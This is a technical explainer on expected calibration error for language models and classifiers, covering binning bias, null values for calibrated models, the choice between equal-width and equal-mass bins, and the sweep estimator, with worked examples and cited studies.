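# Expected calibration error: binning bias, alternative estimators and the number of test questions needed

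## What calibration error is and how the binned estimate is computed

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, its forecasts are well calibrated at that level. Researchers apply the same test to language models, which can give a probability that an answer is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between those probabilities and the actual success rates. It is 0 for a model whose confidence matches its success rate exactly, and 0.10 for one whose confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

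An evaluator has to estimate calibration error from a finite list of right and wrong answers, and the usual method involves choices that change the result. Papers use the name ECE for both the quantity and the method of estimating it, so it helps to distinguish the two.

### The quantity

Write $C$ for confidence, the probability from 0 to 1 that a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration curve gives, for each level of confidence $p$, the true share of correct answers among all answers at that level:

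$$c(p) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid C = p).$$

"All answers" means the answers to every question in the population that a test samples from. A model is perfectly calibrated if $c(p) = p$ at every confidence level $p$ it uses. If $c(0.8) = 0.7$, the model is overconfident by 0.1 at that level; if $c(0.8) = 0.9$, it is underconfident by 0.1.

True calibration error is the average distance between confidence and the curve, with each level weighted by how often the model uses it:

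$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|c(C) - C|\,\big].$$

This is the absolute or L1 form, and it is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out to approximate. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, work mainly with squared distances, which give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c(C) - C)^2\big] \quad\text{(squared)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(c(C) - C)^2\big]} \quad\text{(root mean square, RMS)}.$$

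Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Suppose one model's confidence is off by 0.05 on every answer, while another's is off by 0.10 on half its answers and exactly right on the rest. Both have an absolute error of 0.05, but the RMS error is 0.05 for the first and about 0.071 for the second. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove that the absolute error never exceeds the RMS error. They also prove a lower bound in terms of over- and underconfidence, which simplifies to the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. A model that averages 0.90 confidence and gets 70 per cent right therefore has a calibration error of at least 0.20.

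Two papers can report quite different figures for the same model because one squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy and the other takes their absolute values. Kumar and colleagues use "calibration error" for the root-mean-square (RMS) form and "ECE" for the absolute form.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model generates an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. This product is tiny for long answers, so evaluators often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the answer's probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction.

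The evaluator can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer, which works even where a company does not expose token probabilities. Or she can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence, so eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two more families of methods: training a separate model to predict correctness and fitting a small classifier to the model's internal activations.

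According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning, which concerns its chance of solving the question, from the confidence it states afterwards, which concerns the particular answer it produced. Calibration error therefore depends on the model, the way its confidence is extracted and the population of questions.

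Whatever the source, the evaluator reduces the task to a yes/no problem. If the model gives the four options of a question probabilities of 0.62, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.07, she keeps the top answer, sets $C = 0.62$, records $Y = 1$ if that option is correct and $Y = 0$ otherwise, and ignores the other three probabilities. Kumar and colleagues describe this reduction and note that it can hide errors in the discarded probabilities. For example, a diagnostic system could be calibrated on its leading diagnosis but badly miscalibrated on the 10 per cent it gives to an aggressive cancer. Questions without fixed options can be handled the same way, given a rule for marking answers right or wrong, such as an exact match or a passed software test. Calibration error is then computed from the pairs $(C, Y)$ alone.

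### From the curve to the binned estimate

The calibration curve is not directly observable because each question yields only one outcome, right or wrong. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8132 to exactly one answer and that answer is correct, the observed success rate at 0.8132 is 100 per cent, but a single outcome gives almost no information about $c(0.8132)$.

Using single outcomes in place of the curve can greatly overstate calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.8 is right on four-fifths of its answers. It misses by 0.2 on those and by 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.32, although its true calibration error is 0. Guo and colleagues note that when confidence varies continuously, no finite sample is enough to compute the conditional probability in the definition. Kumar and colleagues go further, saying that it is impossible even to estimate this probability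 without assuming that the curve is smooth, which nobody can verify in practice.

The standard way out is to pool answers of similar confidence. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins and sorts the $n$ answers into them. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ answers, she computes the mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$ and the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$. The binned ECE is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

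$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Replacing the absolute gap with its square gives the binned squared error, and the square root of that gives the binned RMS error. Plotting $\mathrm{acc}_b$ against $\mathrm{conf}_b$ gives a reliability diagram. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above. The plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so the largest gap may come from only a few questions.

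The accuracy in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the share of correct answers among all answers whose confidence falls in that bin's interval. But accuracy may vary considerably with confidence within the interval, so binned ECE estimates a coarser quantity than true calibration error. Its bias depends on both the number of bins and the number of questions.

The name and the formula come from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, where they were used to evaluate a method for correcting the outputs of two-class classifiers. The researchers used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases in each bin. Two years later, Guo and colleagues adapted the score to neural networks with many classes. They measured how often the top prediction was correct, instead of how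 often the case was positive, and used 15 bins of equal width. Most of their image and document classifiers had a binned ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, but a 110-layer network reached 0.165 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. The reliability diagram is older than either paper, and Guo and colleagues credit it to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

### Current practice

Work on language models still uses the bin counts from the earlier work on classifiers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes ECE as the most common measure of calibration, though its own experiments use a variant that picks the number of bins automatically. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) treats ten equal-width bins as the standard version, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of inflated stated confidence, uses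 ten throughout. Fifteen bins are just as easy to find. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) takes the figure from Guo and colleagues. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) uses ECE with 15 equal-width bins as its primary metric for recent commercial models, and reports a median ECE across tasks of 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. Finlay and colleagues also use binned ECE for their headline result, which is that their training method reduced it by 52.5 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that authors rarely justify their binning choices.

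"Usual" here means usual among people who measure calibration at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

Before binning, evaluators must decide how to handle answers that carry no usable confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) leaves them out of the calibration metrics but counts them in the accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 models on 200 private four-option questions, instead replaces each refusal with a random option at 0.25 confidence, because dropping refusals would favor models that decline the hard questions.

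### A worked example

For example, a model might answer 100 test questions with confidences between 0.5 and 1, with 20 answers in each of five bins.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
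| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Each bin has a weight of 20/100, so the four bins with a gap of 0.05 contribute 0.01 each, and the binned ECE is 0.04. For the squared error, the same four bins contribute $0.2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0005$ each, which makes 0.002, and the RMS error is $\sqrt{0.002} \approx 0.045$. Overall, the model got 73 of the 100 questions right at a mean confidence of 0.75. The difference is only 0.02 because the underconfident second bin offsets one of the overconfident ones.

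The same data show how calibration differs from accuracy and from the Brier score, the mean of $(C - Y)^2$ over all answers. If every answer has exactly its bin's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.1775. Only 0.002 of this is squared calibration error. The remaining 0.1755 arises because answers with the same confidence can be right or wrong. For example, half of the 20 answers at 0.55 were correct. Replacing all 100 confidences with 0.73 leaves accuracy at 73 per cent and reduces the binned ECE to 0, but it raises the Brier score to 0.197 because the confidences no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

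A confidence signal can have a low ECE without being useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence signals on 842 matched questions, of which the models got 28 per cent right. After recalibration, stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed near the base rate. Agreement among sampled answers had a higher ECE (0.070 with 15 bins) but the lowest Brier score, 0.147. A better Brier score therefore does not establish better calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model on ConfidenceBench based on its Brier score.

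If the model's accuracy had matched its confidence in every bin, it would have had 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 correct answers. It had 10, 14, 14, 16 and 19. One answer changes the accuracy of a 20-question bin by 0.05, so the measured error of 0.04 comes entirely from four bins that are each one answer away from a perfect match. That error could be evidence that the model is miscalibrated, or it could be about what a perfectly calibrated model would score on 100 questions.

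## How the number of bins and the sample size bias the estimate

Binned ECE can be lower or higher than the true calibration error. If a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors cancel and the estimate comes out too low. This is discretisation bias, and asking more questions does not remove it. If a bin holds only a few answers, its accuracy will differ from its mean confidence by chance, and the formula counts that difference as miscalibration. This is noise bias, and it makes the estimate too high. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats both as errors that any estimate of ECE must account for. For a given number of questions, using more bins reduces cancellation but increases noise bias, because each bin holds fewer answers.

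### Opposite errors cancel inside a bin

To see discretisation bias on its own, imagine a test with unlimited questions, so that chance plays no part. Write $D = c(C) - C$ for the gap between the calibration curve and the confidence, which is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. If bin $b$ covers the interval $I_b$, binned ECE settles at

$$\sum_{b} \Pr(C \in I_b)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid C \in I_b]\,\big|.$$

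Within each bin, the absolute value of the average gap cannot exceed the average of the absolute gaps:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid C \in I_b]\,\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|D| \,\big|\, C \in I_b\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, the absolute value of a bin's average gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the average absolute gap within the bin. The same holds for squared gaps, because both functions are convex. Weighting each bin by its share of the answers and adding up the bins shows that binning can lower the population calibration error but never raise it. Kumar and colleagues prove this for both absolute and squared gaps. They also point out that splitting a bin can only bring the binned error closer to the true one. The coarsest choice is a single bin, which compares overall accuracy with mean confidence.

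Binning lowers the absolute error only when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes sign inside a bin, so that positive and negative gaps cancel. A model that is overconfident at every level therefore has no discretisation bias, however wide the bins. For example, a model might make half its predictions with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, where it is underconfident by 0.05, and half between 0.9 and 1, where it is overconfident by 0.05. Two bins of width 0.1 give an error of 0.05, while one bin of width 0.2 gives 0. Binning lowers the squared error whenever the gap varies within a bin, even if its sign stays the same.

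Discretisation bias also disappears if the model's confidence takes only a few distinct values and each has its own bin. All answers in a bin then have the same confidence, so overconfidence at one level cannot cancel underconfidence at another. For example, confidence measured as agreement among ten sampled answers can take only eleven values.

When confidence is continuous, binning can hide nearly all of the true calibration error. For any set of bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. All confidences lie between 0.49 and 0.51. In a bin where they average 0.50, the model gets every question right if its confidence falls in the lower half of the bin's range and every question wrong if it falls in the upper half. The bin's accuracy is therefore 0.50, equal to its mean confidence. At any single confidence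 level, however, the true success rate is either 1 or 0, which is at least 0.49 away from the confidence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar example with two bins, where the true error is 1/2 and the binned error is $\varepsilon/4$ for a small parameter $\varepsilon$.

### Evidence from an image classifier

No one expects a real model's curve to drop from 1 to 0 within 0.01 of confidence. Kumar and colleagues tested how much cancellation matters in practice on VGG16, an image-recognition network that correctly classifies 64.3 per cent of photographs in the ImageNet collection. They divided 50,000 validation images into three parts. They used the first 20,000 to recalibrate the model by Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with a few parameters to turn the model's outputs into better probabilities. They used the next 5,000 to place the bin boundaries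 so that each bin held the same number of images, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the binned RMS error. They repeated the measurement with different numbers of bins and computed 90 per cent confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples (repeated random draws from the test data).

With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. With finer bins it was at least twice as high, a statistically significant increase. The absolute error on ImageNet also rose with the number of bins, whether the bins had equal counts or equal widths. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the model was 93.1 per cent accurate and the researchers had only 8,000 images for the final measurement. The RMS error showed a similar pattern there, but the researchers call the absolute error results inconclusive because the intervals were wide.

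On any fixed set of answers, splitting a bin can never reduce binned ECE, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. With one answer per bin, the previous section's calibrated model, which always reports 0.8, would have a binned ECE of about 0.32. An estimate that rises with the number of bins is therefore not enough to establish Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that earlier work reported calibration errors that were too low. Judging the ImageNet result requires knowing how much of the rise would occur by chance alone.

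### What a perfectly calibrated model scores

The null value is an estimator's expected score for a perfectly calibrated model on a test of a given size. For binned ECE, it is always above 0 because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to the score whether they are positive or negative.

Suppose $n$ answers fall into $B$ equal-mass bins, meaning bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so that each contains $m = n/B$. The gap in a bin is the average of $Y_i - C_i$ over its $m$ answers. If the model is perfectly calibrated, each of these differences has mean 0 and variance $C_i(1-C_i)$. For a bin narrow enough that its confidences are all close to some value $p$, the gap therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

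$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent differences is approximately normal. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ has an average absolute value of $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80s$. Averaging over the bins gives the null value:

$$\text{null value} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}\;\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{C(1-C)}\Big].$$

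If confidences are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the last factor is $\pi/8 \approx 0.393$, and the null value is about $0.313\sqrt{B/n}$. A uniform spread from 0.5 to 1 gives the same figure, because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is symmetric around 0.5.

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.121 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

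With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would thus have an average ECE of about 0.086 on a 200-question test from chance alone. On 10,000 questions, the average would be 0.012. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so chance accounts for very little of the 0.165 that Guo and colleagues found there.

For the worked example in the previous section, which had 100 questions, five bins and a binned ECE of 0.04, the formula gives a null value of about 0.07. An exact binomial calculation, with every answer at its bin's mean confidence, gives 0.069, so the normal approximation is adequate here. It also shows that a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.04 or more in about 92 per cent of such tests, so the measured 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration. It does not establish good calibration either, since a moderately miscalibrated model could easily score the same.

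The values in the table depend on how the model's confidences are distributed. With 1,000 questions and 15 bins, the null value is about 0.049 for a calibrated model whose confidences are all near 0.5, but only 0.021 if they are all near 0.95. The normal approximation becomes less reliable near 0 and 1, where a bin may contain only one or two unexpected outcomes, or none. Simulating the null value is safer for a model with confidences in these ranges. The simulation keeps the model's confidences, marks each answer correct at random with probability equal to its confidence, computes binned ECE, and averages the result over many repetitions.

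### Noise in the squared error

For squared gaps the calculation needs no normal approximation. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the exact expected value of the binned squared error:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\,w_b\,\mu_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}\Big(1-(1-w_b)^n\Big)\right].$$

Here $w_b$ is the probability that an answer falls in bin $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the mean and variance of $Y - C$ within the bin. The terms $w_b\mu_b^2$ add up to the error that would remain with unlimited questions, and the rest is noise. The factor in round brackets is the probability that the bin contains at least one answer, which is close to 1 in a test of reasonable size.

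Each bin therefore adds about $\sigma_b^2/n$, so the total grows in proportion to $B/n$. For a calibrated model with uniform confidences and $B$ equal bins, the total is about $B/(6n)$. With 15 bins and 1,000 questions that is 0.0025, giving an RMS error of 0.05. The null value for the absolute error in the same setting is 0.038, so an RMS estimate needs its own baseline.

We can use this to check the ImageNet result. The recalibrated model was right on 64.3 per cent of images, so if its mean confidence was close to that, the average of $p(1-p)$ was at most about 0.23. With 25,000 images, each additional bin then adds no more than about 0.000009 to the squared error. The RMS estimate rose from 0.02 to 0.04, which is an increase of 0.0012 in squared error. If noise were the only cause, this would take about 130 extra bins, for a total of about 145. A doubling with well under 145 bins is therefore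 good evidence that the 15-bin estimate missed real miscalibration, though with several hundred bins, noise alone could produce it.

### Why noise hurts good models most

Noise inflates the measured absolute gap most when the true gap is small. Suppose the true gap in a bin is $\delta$ and chance adds an error with standard deviation $s$. If $\delta = 0$, every chance deviation counts as miscalibration, and the measured gap averages $0.80s$. If $\delta$ is large compared with $s$, deviations in one direction increase the measured gap and deviations in the other reduce it, so they nearly average out.

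The change is rapid. In a bin of 20 answers with accuracy near 0.75, $s$ is about 0.097. Noise adds 0.077 to the expected gap if the true gap is 0, but only 0.016 if it is 0.097 and less than 0.002 if it is twice that. (The expected squared gap behaves differently: noise adds roughly the same amount whatever the true gap, although the effect on its square root still shrinks as the true error grows.)

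Noise therefore shrinks the measured differences in calibration between models, because it raises the ECE of a well-calibrated model considerably and that of a badly calibrated one only slightly. If a developer recalibrates a model and halves its true calibration error, binned ECE on a small test will usually fall by less than half.

A larger test reduces the bias only if the number of answers per bin grows too. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that binned ECE otherwise reaches a "noise floor". If the bins keep narrowing while the number of answers in each stays bounded over some range of confidence, the expected score of a perfectly calibrated model stays above a fixed positive number, however large the test. The formula for the null value depends on $B$ and $n$ only through their ratio, so with ten answers per bin and uniform confidences, the null value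 is about 0.10 whether the test has a thousand questions or a million.

### Choosing the number of bins

The expected value of binned ECE can lie above or below the true calibration error, because discretisation lowers it and noise raises it. The two biases may cancel. The best number of bins depends on how fast each bias changes. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive bounds on both biases for the absolute error. Roelofs and colleagues studied the combined bias by simulation, and the next section covers their results.

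Futami and Fujisawa assume that outcomes are binary, as right-or-wrong answers are. They also assume that confidence has a probability density, which rules out repeated values, though they say this loses no generality. Their strongest assumption is that the calibration curve is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in confidence changes the success rate by at most $L$ times as much. This excludes the sudden jumps in the construction by Kumar and colleagues.

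For equal-width bins, which cover equal ranges of confidence, the expected distance between binned ECE and true calibration error is then at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term bounds the discretisation bias. Across a bin of width $1/B$, the curve changes by at most $L/B$ and the confidence by at most $1/B$, so the gap between them changes by at most $(1+L)/B$. The second term bounds the error from using a finite test and grows with the square root of $B/n$, as the null value does. For equal-mass bins, the bound has larger constants but the same dependence on $B$ and $n$ when there are many answers per bin.

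The bound is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$. The bound then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. The theory fixes only the rate at which the number of bins should grow, because the multiplier depends on $L$, which the evaluator does not know. A multiplier of 1 gives about 6 bins for 200 questions, 10 for 1,000 and 22 for 10,000. With $L = 1$, the equal-width bound is smallest at about $2.3\,n^{1/3}$ bins, or 23 bins for 1,000 questions. The bound is then about 0.27, which is far too large to serve as a margin of error for a typical ECE.

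The bound also covers the worst curve the assumptions allow, whose gap could change sign in every bin. If a curve crosses the line of perfect calibration only once or twice, errors cancel only in the bins where it crosses. Discretisation bias then falls faster than $1/B$, and the best number of bins may be smaller than the bound suggests. For tests of a few hundred questions, the null values support using 5 to 10 bins instead of the usual 15. Even with 10 bins and 1,000 questions, a calibrated model still has an expected score of 0.03.

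Binning replaces every confidence in a bin with a single average. Futami and Fujisawa show that this leaves a term of order $1/B$ in their bound however smooth the curve is, so assuming a smoother curve does not improve the rate. They regard this slow convergence as a basic limitation of binning.

### What no estimator can do

No method can estimate calibration error for continuous confidence without assuming that the calibration curve is smooth. Extending the construction by Kumar and colleagues shows why.

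Consider two models whose confidences are spread continuously around 0.8. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second has a calibration curve that switches irregularly between 0 and 1 over very short intervals and equals 1 on four-fifths of every slightly longer stretch, so its true calibration error is about $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. If the intervals are short enough compared with the spacing of the test confidences, both models produce distinct confidences with one outcome each, about 80 per cent of them correct, and no visible pattern in the errors. No calculation on these data can reliably distinguish an error of 0 from an error of 0.32. A larger test would reveal this particular curve, but for a test of any size there is a faster-switching curve that it would miss.

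Such a curve is implausible for a language model, so it is reasonable to assume some smoothness. But the data cannot confirm this assumption, so an estimate of true calibration error for continuous confidence always depends partly on it. The binned population error does not require the assumption, and an evaluator can estimate it as a lower limit on the true error.

Even where smoothness is not an issue, the absolute error has no unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average whatever the true value. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove this for a model that always reports 0.5. Suppose it answers correctly with probability $\theta$. Its true calibration error is $|\theta - 1/2|$, and the evaluator sees $n$ independent outcomes. Only the number of correct answers carries information about $\theta$, so an estimator amounts to a list of values $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$,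 where $t_j$ is the estimate it returns after $j$ correct answers. Its expected value is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} t_j \binom{n}{j}\theta^j(1-\theta)^{n-j}.$$

This is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$, whatever the values $t_j$. Every polynomial is smooth, but $|\theta - 1/2|$ has a corner at $\theta = 1/2$, so no polynomial can equal it at every $\theta$. Therefore, no choice of the values $t_j$ gives an unbiased estimator, for any number of questions. Berta and colleagues credit the general result about polynomials to a 1946 paper by Paul Halmos.

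The corner is at perfect calibration, where noise bias is greatest. With 100 questions, binned ECE averages about 0.04 for this model when $\theta = 0.5$. Subtracting 0.04 from every estimate would correct the average there, but at $\theta = 0.7$, where binned ECE already averages about the correct value of 0.20, it would give 0.16. The squared error, $(\theta - 1/2)^2$, has no corner. Because it is a polynomial of degree two, it has an unbiased estimator whenever there are at least two questions. Debiased estimators use this property and subtract the expected noise from the squared gaps.

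## Equal-width and equal-mass bins

A binned ECE depends on both the number of bins and the position of their edges. Equal-width bins have fixed edges, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on. To make equal-mass bins, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of the same size. The choice between the two matters most when confidences are skewed, as they are for most models, which give a large share of their answers a confidence near 1.

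### The same 500 answers in both schemes

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gives 80 per cent of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or above. With ten bins, the two schemes place the answers like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 0 | bins 1–3, all empty | none |
| 0.3–0.4 | 2 | bin 4 | bin 1 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 3 | bin 5 | bin 1 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 8 | bin 6 | bin 1 |
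| 0.6–0.7 | 12 | bin 7 | bin 1 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 | bin 8 | bin 1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 50 | bin 9 | bin 2 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | bin 10 | bins 3–10, 50 in each |

The two schemes miss different errors. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time at every confidence from 0.9 to 1, it is underconfident at 0.91 and overconfident at 0.99. These answers add 0.02 to the true calibration error, but the single equal-width bin that contains them has a mean confidence of 0.95 and shows no gap. The eight equal-mass bins in this range recover the full 0.02. Conversely, if the model is right 66 per cent of the time at every confidence from 0.3 to 0.8, the first equal-mass bin misses an error of about 0.009 that the equal-width bins would detect. Equal-mass binning misses less because its wide first bin holds only a tenth of the answers.

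Noise also varies more across the equal-width bins than across the equal-mass bins. If a model is perfectly calibrated, any gap between accuracy and confidence is due to chance. The standard deviation of this gap is about 0.34 in the two-answer bin and 0.01 in the 400-answer bin, compared with about 0.01 to 0.07 in the equal-mass bins.

Equal-mass bins spread noise more evenly, but they do not always reduce the total. The two-answer bin is very unreliable, but it has a weight of only 2/500 in the absolute error. If confidences are spread evenly within each row of the table, the null value is about 0.022 for equal-width bins and 0.028 for equal-mass bins, which divide the 400 most confident answers into eight smaller groups. For the squared error, equal-width bins are noisier, because every occupied bin with confidences near $p$ adds about $p(1-p)/n$ of noise, however few answers it holds.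 Sparse bins at middling confidence, where $p(1-p)$ is largest, then add as much noise as full ones. The square root of the expected squared error is about 0.051 for equal-width bins and 0.038 for equal-mass bins.

In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in two-class tasks such as fraud detection, where nearly all predictions are close to 0. They point out that equal-mass bins still require choosing the number of bins, and propose an algorithm that sets the bin edges to minimise estimation error, with a minimum and maximum number of cases per bin.

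Some language-model evaluations have switched to equal-mass bins because some equal-width bins contain few answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does so for four-option questions, where few answers have a confidence below 0.25. It uses 11 bins for 1,000 answers, following Sturges' rule, which sets the number of bins for $n$ answers at $\log_2 n + 1$, rounded up.

Other papers fix the size of the bins instead of their number. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, computed RMS calibration error with 100 predictions per bin. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests language models, uses 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proof-writing tasks, uses 40 and takes its code from an earlier benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Because of the noise floor described in the previous section, a calibrated model with uniformly distributed confidences has an RMS calibration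 error of about 0.065 with bins of 40, however long the test.

### Bias when the true error is known

Evaluators cannot check an estimate on real data because the true calibration error is unknown. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, therefore simulated models whose true error they could calculate. They started from the outputs of ten image classifiers, four trained on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted a beta distribution to the confidences and a simple parametric curve to the relation between confidence and accuracy. Together, the two fits determine the simulated model's true error exactly. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from each pair of fits, applied each estimator and subtracted the true error from its average result. They used the RMS form of the error and 15 bins.

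The simulated models are only approximate copies of the real ones. For a DenseNet-40 network on CIFAR-100, the binned error was 23.1 per cent on the real data and averaged 19.7 per cent in simulation. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 6.7 and 8.4 per cent. The comparison between estimators is still valid because all of them were tested on the same simulated data, but the size of the bias could differ for a real classifier.

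Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins on all three image datasets, both for ordinary binned ECE and for the two modified estimators tested. The advantage was smallest on ImageNet, where the confidences were least skewed. Nixon and colleagues had found in 2019 that equal-mass bins give more consistent rankings of recalibration methods.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model by keeping the confidence distribution fitted to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 and setting the success rate equal to the confidence. In a million simulated tests of 200 images each, equal-width binning gave a substantial calibration error even though the true error was zero. Applying the previous section's formula for the expected squared error to their fitted distribution gives an RMS error of about 0.07 for equal-width bins and 0.03 for equal-mass bins. Nearly all of the confidences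 are close to 1, and the few lower ones are spread across the lower equal-width bins, with only one or two in each.

In another simulation with 200 answers, Roelofs and colleagues found that an equal-width estimate of 12 per cent could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With 5,000 answers, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be 2 percentage points too high.

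These results support equal-mass bins for RMS error on skewed confidences. They are weaker evidence about the absolute error, for which equal-mass bins had the higher null value in the 500-answer example. Roelofs and colleagues list the absolute error among the measures still to be tested.

### The sweep estimator

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed an estimator that sets the number of equal-mass bins from the data. It assumes that the calibration curve never falls, so that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right. If accuracy drops from one bin to the next, the estimator treats the drop as noise and as a sign that the bins have become too small. The procedure is as follows:

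1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Check that accuracy does not fall from any bin to the next.
3. If the check succeeds, repeat it with one more bin.
4. At the first failure, go back to the previous number of bins and compute the binned error with that.

In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep had the lowest bias overall, with a mean absolute bias of about 0.35 percentage points. A debiased estimator that uses equal-mass bins and subtracts the expected noise had a mean absolute bias of about 0.50 points, but it did better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models. When confidences were uniform and calibration was perfect, four bins or fewer gave the least bias, and the sweep used too many.

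The researchers also tested whether a better estimator leads to better decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, they used binned ECE and the sweep to choose among three recalibration methods:

- histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin
- isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls
- temperature scaling, which rescales the model's outputs with a single parameter

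The reference choice in each case was the method with the lowest error according to fitted curves. Choosing by binned ECE gave the same method in 3 of 10 cases, about as often as choosing at random would, while choosing by the sweep gave the same method in 7 of 10.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two estimators differed in only four cases, all in favor of the sweep, and four flips of a fair coin would all land the same way one time in eight. The reference is also an estimate, and the researchers fitted only curves that never fall, which is the same assumption the sweep makes.

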